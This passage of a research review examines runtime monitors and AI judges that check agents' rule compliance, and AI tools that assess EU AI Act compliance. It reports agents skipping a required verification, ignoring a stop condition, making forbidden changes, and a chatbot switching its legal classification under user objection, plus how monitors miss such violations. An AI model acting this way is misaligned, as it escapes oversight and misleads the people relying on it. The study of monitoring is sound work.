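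Random noise may also be a poor model of real mistakes. A labelling program that does not recognise one country's ID numbers would miss them every time, and an average error rate would not reveal it. Kahani and colleagues suggest blocking an event when its labels are uncertain and the data is sensitive. This would catch more violations but also stop more permitted work.

Checking the rules took a median of 1.8 microseconds per event, which is negligible compared with the time a language model call takes. A more accurate labelling program would probably take much longer to run than the rule checks.

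### Watching what programs do

A monitor that reads only tool calls can detect that an agent ran a program, but not which files the program changed. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) moves the checks on coding agents into the operating system, where the program's own actions are visible. One of its rules stops an agent from committing code (recording changes in a project's history) unless the tests have passed since the last edit.

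Zheng and colleagues had an AI agent translate 607 written rules into ActPlane's language, at about three cents each. They then tested ActPlane on 190 runs, using 38 rules. It detected 77.2% of the 114 runs that broke a rule, while three systems that check prompts or tool calls detected 34–40%.

ActPlane also intervened wrongly in 18 of the 76 compliant runs, or about 24%. Some of those runs were designed to resemble violations, so the rate may be lower in ordinary work. Seventeen of the 18 errors occurred because the translated rule was broader than the original. A company could reduce these errors by checking the translations before using them.

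When ActPlane detects a violation, it tells the agent which rule the agent broke and how to comply. Agents then complied in 97.7% of cases, compared with 31.4% when they received only a generic refusal. But on the compliant runs, the version with explanations made 18 errors, while the version with generic refusals made one. Agents may follow a mistaken explanation as readily as a correct one.

Detection rose to 94.7% after the translating agent revised the rules that had missed violations. This figure is probably too optimistic, because the researchers reran only the 28 missed cases. The revised rules might have missed other violations or flagged more permitted work.

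ActPlane slowed agents' work by 1.9% with 32 rules active, and by up to 8.4% on a much heavier task, compiling the Linux kernel. No rule fired in these measurements, so they leave out the time an agent spends redoing blocked work.

### Rules that span several steps

An agent can break a rule by skipping a step. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen et al., 2026) describes an agent that processes video from a car to find moving objects. It first estimates how the camera moved, then uses that estimate to separate pedestrians and other cars from the background. The rules require the agent to check the estimate before using it. The agent skipped this check, but every tool call looked normal and the final file passed its format test.

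VIGIL is built to catch such cases. A language model translates the written rules into a formal language. A solver, a program that tests whether logical statements are consistent, then compares the translated rules with the record of the run. The solver can test whether the estimate the agent uses is the one that was checked, so checking a different file would not satisfy the rule.

On 152 runs, VIGIL caught 69 of 72 violations and flagged 8 of 80 permitted runs. Claude Opus 4.6, judging the same runs, caught 48 violations and flagged 5 permitted runs. VIGIL's advantage almost disappeared on AgentDojo, a set of office tasks in which attackers plant instructions in what the agent reads. Most violations in AgentDojo are visible in a single action, so VIGIL seems worthwhile mainly for rules about the order of actions or how data moves between steps.

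As with ActPlane, errors in translating the written rules caused some of the false alarms. One rule restricted bulk changes to a calendar, but the translation dropped the word "bulk", so VIGIL flagged an agent that had moved a single appointment. VIGIL also missed violations when the relevant steps happened inside a program and never appeared in its record.

VIGIL took 4.38 seconds per run on average. The solver accounted for only 0.27 seconds, and the model's translation took most of the rest. A company could save translation time by storing translated rules for reuse.

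Li and colleagues also tested VIGIL on 216 runs with published "skills", packages of instructions and tools for agents. They confirmed 34 of its 44 alerts. In one case, Databricks' instructions required the agent to stop if its software was out of date, but the agent carried on after a version check failed. In another, NVIDIA's instructions set no limit on resubmitting failed jobs, so an agent kept using expensive processors. NVIDIA acknowledged this gap in its instructions.

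### Where the 29.3% figure comes from

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) applied five general rules to recordings from AgentDojo without running the agents again. One rule required approval before any irreversible action. The rules fired on 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of 22% to 38%) and on 70.1% of the successful attacks. Zheng and colleagues, a different group from ActPlane's, cite the 29.3% figure in their study of commit guards.

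The false alarms are due more to the recordings than to the rules. In AgentDojo, the user sends one message at the start and cannot approve anything later, so the approval rule fired on every irreversible action it recognised. In the banking tasks, where payments are part of the job, the rules fired on 97% of successful attacks but also on 79% of harmless runs. Kekatos and colleagues consider the overall false-alarm rate too high for blocking actions, and recommend using such rules only to select runs for human review.

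A more specific payment rule flagged a transfer only if the recipient had not appeared in the account's earlier records. It reduced the share of harmless banking runs flagged from 44% to 24%, but detection also fell, from 79% to 70%. The percentages for harmless runs are based on only 25 runs, but the rule also removed 75 false alarms from a larger set of 700 runs by various models.

Approvals appear in records when agents must ask for them. Kekatos and colleagues examined 1,980 recordings from a customer-service benchmark whose agents must get confirmation before they change anything. In 52.5% of the recordings, the user gave permission before the change. An approval rule could work much better on such records. The researchers recommend that future logs record 12 fields per event, including the time, an approval number, and the state before and after the action.

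The timing of the checks also matters. In 52% of the successful attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful step, and in another 18%, one fired only at that step. A monitor that checks actions before they take effect could in principle stop the attacks in both groups, but one that reads the log afterwards would be too late for the 18%.

### How reliable are AI judges?

Companies also use language models to judge agents' work, especially when a rule is hard to write as code. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tested such judges on 2,160 simulated customer-service conversations in which agents could change an airline's or a shop's records. The benchmark scores each conversation by comparing the final records with the correct ones. GPT-4.1-mini judged each conversation twice and gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the benchmark only 56.2% of the time.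 It passed 929 of the 1,007 conversations that the benchmark failed.

Im and a colleague then labelled 120 of the conversations by hand. In 11, the agent had made a change it should not have made, such as cancelling a booking against the airline's policy. The table shows how several judges handled these 11 conversations and the 55 that were fully correct.

| Method | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Correct conversations failed (of 55) |
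|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with the policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 40 |
| Simple rule | 0 | 2 |

Giving the policy to the stronger model made it much stricter but no better at telling good conversations from bad ones. A company that tested this judge only on violations would see a perfect score and miss the false alarms.

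The simple rule flags a conversation if the agent changed the records when the task called for no change, or left them unchanged when it called for one. It caught all 11 forbidden changes almost by definition, since each was an unexpected change. It missed 25 conversations in which a change was due but the agent made the wrong one or made it at the wrong time. Adding the rule to an AI judge would still take little effort, provided the company can specify in advance which requests should lead to a change.

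People also found policy compliance hard to judge. The two annotators initially agreed on it in 65% of conversations, and in 74% after they settled on a narrower definition. Calling every conversation compliant would have matched their final labels about 69% of the time, and none of the four main methods that Im compared did better. Some of this disagreement is about what the policy means, so a stronger model may not resolve it. The tests of C-Trace had a similar problem. GPT-4o-mini, working from the text of the GDPR, agreed with the researchers' scoring on all the erasure violations it checked but on only 71% of the consent violations.

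AI checks can also fail when the surrounding software gives them incomplete information. Im used a language model to verify each of the agents' changes before it took effect, but this did not significantly reduce forbidden changes. In one conversation, the verifier rejected a valid change to an order five times because the order's status was unconfirmed. The status was in the record, but the software had passed the verifier only the first 800 characters of each message.

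### Why rare violations produce mostly false alarms

Suppose the insurer's agents take 100,000 actions, of which 100 break a rule. A monitor that detects 77% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of permitted actions will raise 77 true alarms and 1,998 false ones (2% of 99,900). About one alarm in 27 will be real. If each alarm takes three minutes to review, staff will spend about 104 hours finding those 77 violations.

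The share of alarms that are real is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of actions that break a rule, d is the detection rate and f is the false positive rate. The next table applies this formula to the rates from the studies. It is only a rough comparison, because the studies measured whole runs instead of single actions and used different tasks.

| Monitor | Violations detected | Permitted work flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
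|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 77% | 2% | 77 | 1,998 | 3.7% |
| VIGIL | 96% | 10% | 96 | 9,990 | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 as judge | 67% | 6% | 67 | about 6,200 | 1.1% |
| ActPlane | 77% | 24% | 77 | about 23,700 | 0.3% |
| General rules on AgentDojo | 70% | 29% | 70 | about 29,200 | 0.2% |

Catching more violations would hardly help here. Even if the monitor in the example caught all 100, fewer than 5% of its alarms would be real. The false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.08% for half the alarms to be real at 77% detection.

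VIGIL did much better than this on the published skills, where 34 of its 44 alerts were correct. But at least 34 of those 216 runs, about 16%, contained a violation. In a well-run claims pipeline, where violations are rare, a far larger share of the same monitor's alerts would be false.

The insurer could let software block an action only when it breaks an exact rule, such as a spending limit, which should rarely be triggered by mistake. It could use less precise rules to choose cases for human review, up to the number its reviewers can handle. It also needs to measure false alarms on its own ordinary work, because a test set of mostly violations is a poor guide to how often the monitor will interrupt legitimate payments.

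### Harms that no rule on a single action can express

Many ordinary workplace rules depend on more than one action. Zheng and colleagues, in their work on ActPlane, classified 1,361 rules that 64 software projects had written for coding agents. A monitor could check 29% of the rules by looking at one action, but had to inspect the contents of a file for another 38%. A further 17% concerned matters such as reasoning or style that leave no trace in the system's actions. The remaining 16% depended on earlier events, and 81% of the projects had at least one rule of this kind.

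The harms in the next table can all occur while every separate action is within its limits.

| Harm | Why each action looks acceptable | What a monitor would need |
|---|---|---|
| An agent uses an estimate that nobody has checked | It is allowed to use estimates | A record of checks on that particular estimate |
| Three agents each give a customer $40 when the cap is $100 | Each credit is within the agent's own limit | A running total shared by all three |
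| An agent pays a fraudster | The amount is normal | The account's earlier payees |
| Sellers' agents raise prices together | Each seller may set its own price | All the sellers' prices and costs |
| The insurer pays $4,200 for a claim worth $2,900 | The payment is under the $5,000 limit | The invoice, and a judgement about what it covers |

Rules about history can deal with the first three if the right records exist and the monitor can read them. In the commit-guard study, all the guards tested let an agent draw on a shared quota that had just run out, because the quota was not in the record the guards checked.

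Price increases are harder to check because even a complete history may not show whether collusion or a shared rise in costs caused them. The overpaid claim is also hard to check because someone must first identify which invoice items belong to it.

Kekatos and colleagues measured how much this limits general rules by applying their five rules to R-Judge, a collection of agent records whose harms mostly concern content, such as unsafe advice or leaked private information. The rules flagged only 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones, so they barely distinguished the two.

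### Has anyone tested monitors on interacting agents?

None of these studies shows how well a monitor works when several agents pass work to one another. C-Trace's four agents worked separately, and the AgentDojo recordings are also of agents working alone. ActPlane can give a sub-agent stricter rules than its parent, but its main test used one agent at a time. In the commit-guard study, four scripted agents used a database while up to 16 other programs changed it, but the agents did not exchange messages.

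Some monitors are designed for teams of agents. In *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025) built Omega, which checks agents' tool calls and the messages between them, and keeps a log that reveals tampering. They report that its policies stopped a range of attacks in MCP-SecBench, a security benchmark for the protocol that connects agents to tools. This result concerns the security of those connections and doesn't show whether a monitor can catch a misunderstanding between two agents.

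Good results for a single agent may not apply to a team, because checking a rule that depends on past events requires the whole team's history. Suppose the shop's support agent records a customer's request to erase her data, but the marketing agent has its own monitor and log. That monitor would have no record of the request and would let the marketing agent keep using her details. If the support agent instead recorded her consent to marketing, the same monitor could block an email she had asked for. A shared log would fix both problems, but it would also put more personal data in one place.

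False alarms also add up along a pipeline, as handoff errors do. Ten independent checks that each wrongly flag 2% of permitted claims would together flag about 18% of them.

Researchers could test a team monitor on Ma and colleagues' simulated company, where service agents together exceeded the cap on customer credit. They could run the simulation with a separate monitor for each agent, then with one monitor that keeps a shared total. Counting how often the agents exceeded the cap and how many legitimate credits were blocked in each run would show whether the shared monitor is worth using.

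## Can AI judge whether a system complies with the law?

A runtime monitor can enforce a $5,000 payment limit because the rule leaves nothing to interpret. Some legal duties are just as precise. Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, the employer with three hiring agents will have to keep their logs for at least six months, and a program can check when the system deletes them. But the Act also requires effective human oversight. No single number is enough to determine whether a recruiter who spends 20 seconds on each ranking is overseeing the system effectively, so someone has to weigh the evidence.

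According to *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), tax software works because the inputs are mostly numbers, the facts are already digital and every piece of evidence links back to a source document. *Unsnarling the Red Tape* (2026) similarly describes automation as best suited to rules that need no human interpretation or outside measurement. Judging whether oversight is "effective" requires both, since someone has to interpret the word and observe the recruiter at work.

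Language models can at least read the relevant documents. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) found that developers have published AI "auditors" on Hugging Face that review models' documentation against the AI Act.

### Combining fixed rules with a language model

*ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for gaps in companies' answers to compliance questionnaires. Fixed rules deal with the clear answers, and a language model classifies the ambiguous ones. The test used 41 answers about nine AI systems, in which two experts had marked 37 gaps, such as a lack of monitoring after launch.

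The rules settled 68% of the cases without an error. Overall, the published rates imply that the system identified 32 of the 37 gaps and made 8 incorrect reports. GPT-4o, given a few examples, identified 24 and made 29 incorrect reports. The combined system made no errors on log retention. It did worst at judging whether the people overseeing an AI know enough about it, which companies describe in very different ways. The test was small, and the researchers had checked their categories against questionnaires from what seem to be the same six kinds of AI, so the system may do worse on unfamiliar answers.

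Even the perfect score covers only what companies wrote. The rule compares the stated retention period with the six-month minimum, so a company that writes "12 months" but deletes its logs after 30 days would pass without complying.

### How closely do models agree with legal experts?

*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) tested models on broader legal standards, including human oversight. Companies rarely publish the documentation they prepare under the AI Act, so the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini write 120 excerpts of such documentation for fictional high-risk systems, used for tasks such as hiring, exam proctoring and credit scoring. Each excerpt concerned one of five articles of the Act. GPT-4.1-mini described a system, planned whether and how the system would break the article, and then wrote the excerpt as the system's provider might. The researchers steered a third of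 the excerpts towards compliance and the rest towards violations.

Three annotators from a team of six law students, law graduates and qualified lawyers rated each excerpt from 1 (very unlikely to comply) to 5 (very likely). Ten language models then rated the same excerpts, and the researchers compared each model's rating with the median human rating.

The main measure was weighted kappa, a version of the kappa score (where 1 is perfect agreement) that penalises large disagreements more heavily. Rating a 1 as a 5 carries 16 times the penalty of rating it as a 2, because the penalty grows with the square of the gap. The table shows five of the ten models.

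| Model | Weighted kappa | Same as human median | Above it | Below it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | 60.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | 57.5% | 16.7% | 25.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.775 | 52.5% | 42.5% | 5.0% |
| Grok 3 mini | 0.730 | 53.3% | 42.5% | 4.2% |
| o3 mini | 0.624 | 44.2% | 54.2% | 1.7% |

Gemini came within one point of the human median on all but 7 excerpts. When it differed, it was usually too strict, which would take up some of a human reviewer's time. o3 mini's errors are more dangerous because it rated compliance above the human median in 54.2% of cases, and a company that trusts a high rating has little reason to check it.

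The annotators' agreement with one another was 0.651 on a different measure, Krippendorff's alpha, which can handle several raters. The two scores don't show that Gemini agrees with lawyers better than lawyers agree among themselves, because the formulas differ and Gemini was compared with a median, which smooths out individual differences, rather than with each annotator. Much of the annotators' disagreement came from one strict annotator and one lenient one, and alpha rises to 0.786 without them.

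A fairer test is whether a model agrees with the remaining annotators as closely as the person it would replace does. Marino and colleagues ran such a test on 60 excerpts with three annotators. Gemini 2.5 Pro was an adequate substitute for all three annotators, GPT-5 and Grok 4 were each adequate for two, and the other seven models were adequate for none.

A model can also match the median and still be wrong. The annotators rated one credit-scoring excerpt 1, 5 and 5, so a model that answered 5 matched the median exactly, even if the person who answered 1 had found a real violation.

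Asking a second model may add little, because GPT-4o and Grok 3 mini agreed with each other (0.92) more than either agreed with the human median, and both often rated compliance too high. Telling GPT-4o to be harsh cut its average overestimate from 0.46 points to 0.13 but lowered its kappa to 0.722.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and nobody seems to have published AIReg-Bench scores for 2026 models. On *EADC* (2026), which tests how well models detect less obvious compliance risks, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored above the human baseline overall, while no open-source model did. Current models would therefore probably score higher on AIReg-Bench than these older ones. But once a model is as close to the median as a typical annotator, a higher score may only mean that it better predicts these particular annotators.

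### Are specialised assistants better?

An employer could buy an assistant built for AI regulation instead of using a general model. Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold (2026), in *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?*, compared the two in the 2026 EU AI Act Q&A Challenge. They wrote 110 open-ended questions, each with up to five points that a correct answer had to include. They tested five specialised assistants, four from companies and one from a university lab, against three general systems. In a harder version, each question followed a long conversation, a simulated user objected that the first answer might contain hallucinations, and only the second answer was scored.

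| Assistant | Type | Fully correct | Fully correct, harder version | Expected legal references cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ansvar AI | Specialised | 90.3% | 87.0% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.5 with excerpts from the Act | General | 89.4% | 89.1% | 90.5% |
| Pharos Labs | Specialised | 89.1% | 86.4% | 93.9% |
| GPT-5.5 with web search | General | 89.1% | 84.8% | 89.7% |
| Antifragile AI | Specialised | 81.2% | 80.0% | 70.8% |
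| Anonymous company | Specialised | 80.6% | 85.2% | 67.7% |
| Unnamed model with built-in search | General | 70.9% | 76.7% | 53.6% |
| Anonymous university lab | Specialised | 62.7% | 61.8% | 66.0% |

Pharos Labs and Ansvar AI beat all three baselines on the overall score, which also rewards short answers, precise references, a professional tone and speed. On correctness alone, they roughly tied with GPT-5.5. In the standard version, little more than one question separates the top four. Pharos Labs and Ansvar AI gained their advantage by giving shorter answers and citing fewer irrelevant articles, which saves time for whoever checks the references.

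How well an answer was written did not indicate whether it was accurate. Nearly every answer met the standard for professional tone, including those from the university lab's assistant, which got more than a third of the questions at least partly wrong.

Some answers marked wrong may have been right. One question asked whether an AI that structures or deduplicates information for a use on the high-risk list is itself high-risk. To pass, an answer had to be a clear "no", and 45 of 48 judgements were fails, typically because the answer said "not necessarily". But the Act's exemption for narrow procedural tasks doesn't apply to systems that profile people, as the challenge's simulated conversation explains, so "not necessarily" is arguably the better answer for software that sorts job applications. Virgolin and colleagues acknowledge that the marking may partly reflect the annotator's preference.

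The questions also cover the law only as of May 1, 2026, before the EU postponed the high-risk rules. An assistant that still gives August 2026 as the start date for those rules could score well on the benchmark but mislead the employer today.

### When the user supplies the facts

Each question in the challenge contained the facts needed to answer it, but in practice the employer has to supply those facts and may get them wrong. For *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) examined 12 public tools, mostly online questionnaires, and saw none that checked whether users' answers were complete or consistent. They warn that relying on these tools may create a "false sense of compliance".

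Ten of the 12 tools covered prohibited practices and the classification of high-risk systems, but only five covered human oversight. Users can easily state a system's purpose in a questionnaire, but judging oversight takes evidence about how people work. Only four of the eight questionnaire tools produced reports that stated the user's legal role. This omission is serious for an employer that connects agents from three suppliers, because most of its duties depend on whether it counts as the provider or only the deployer.

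One chatbot classified a system as prohibited, then changed its answer to high-risk when the user objected. The second answer was correct, but a company that wanted a lighter classification could keep objecting until it got one.

### What documents leave out

An AI model cannot verify documentation just by reading it. In March 2026, an anonymous whistleblower accused the compliance startup Delve of fabricating evidence for security certifications and sending customers to auditors who approved reports without proper checks, according to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026). Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that Delve disputed the claims and attributed similarities between its reports to standard industry templates. To settle the dispute, an assessor would have to compare the reports with the customers' actual systems.

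AIReg-Bench avoids this difficulty because its systems are fictional and have no facts beyond the text. The generator also had instructions about which violations to include. A real provider has a strong incentive to leave violations out, so an assessor has to notice what is missing.

Tests of the model itself provide some independent evidence. COMPL-AI, developed by ETH Zurich and two partners, derives 18 technical requirements from the Act and connects 12 of them to benchmarks, according to *VERA* (2026). COMPL-AI's developers say it is not official software for auditing legal compliance. A benchmark score also doesn't show how the model behaves with the employer's tools, data and recruiters.

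None of these tests examines several suppliers' agents working together. If the hiring system marked a candidate down because one agent's summary left out the parental leave, each supplier's documentation could still be accurate and earn a 5. Researchers could test whether AI assessors catch such a fault by giving them three suppliers' documents, with and without logs from a joint run in which it occurs. The difference in results would show how much the assessors miss when they have only the documents.

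### Dividing the work

For the hiring system, a sensible division might look like this:

| Task | Who should do it | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Check that the system keeps every log for six months | Software | The stored logs and deletion records |
| Check that the interview agent introduces itself as an AI | Software | The opening message of each interview |
| Find gaps and contradictions in suppliers' documents | AI, with an expert reviewing the findings and a sample of the rest | The documents and the relevant articles |
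| Work out whether the employer is a provider | AI drafts an analysis and a lawyer confirms it | Contracts, and a record of who built or changed what |
| Judge whether recruiters oversee the rankings effectively | A person, with AI organising the evidence | Tests with planted errors, and time spent on each case |
| Decide whether to launch or stop the system | A named person with the authority to do so | All of the above |

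The expert needs to sample documents the AI approved as well as those it flagged, because errors like o3 mini's occur among the approvals. A person needs to make the last decision because it involves accepting a risk to job applicants, and a regulator or court will want to know who accepted that risk and why.

### The case for going further

Marino and colleagues cite estimates that assessing one system can take two and a half days and cost €7,500, a heavier burden for a small company than for a large one. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, argue that future agents will do much of this work cheaply. Agents could test other AI systems, compile transparency reports, follow changes in the law and turn new requirements into internal procedures. Regulation would then slow innovation less, so governments would have less reason to choose between regulation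 and innovation.

In *Toward Compliance Zero*, Ohm (2025) makes a stronger version of this argument, expecting automation to bring compliance costs close to zero. O'Keefe and Frazier expect larger costs to remain because some duties require physical work or human participation. Others require time to pass, such as a mandatory six-month wait before a release, which no agent can shorten.

One proposal is to use "automatability triggers", under which a regulation would take effect only once AI could do enough of the compliance work to keep the cost below a set level. This would protect companies from having to comply while it was still expensive, but the people the rule protects would have to wait. Somebody would also have to decide when AI had reached that point, and companies that wanted a delay would have a reason to argue that it hadn't. If the test measured only paperwork, a rule on human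 oversight could take effect once AI wrote convincing descriptions of the oversight, even if nobody could yet check the oversight itself cheaply.

O'Keefe and Frazier also suggest that using such AI properly could count as evidence of compliance. That seems reasonable for log retention, where software can inspect the logs directly. It is harder to justify for oversight, since an employer could formally follow a tool's advice while its recruiters still approve every ranking.

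The best argument for more automation may be that it allows more frequent checks. Lawyers are too expensive to reassess the hiring system every time a supplier updates an agent, but an AI could reread the documents each time and refer any changed conclusions to a lawyer. The employer would still have to rerun its joint tests after each update.
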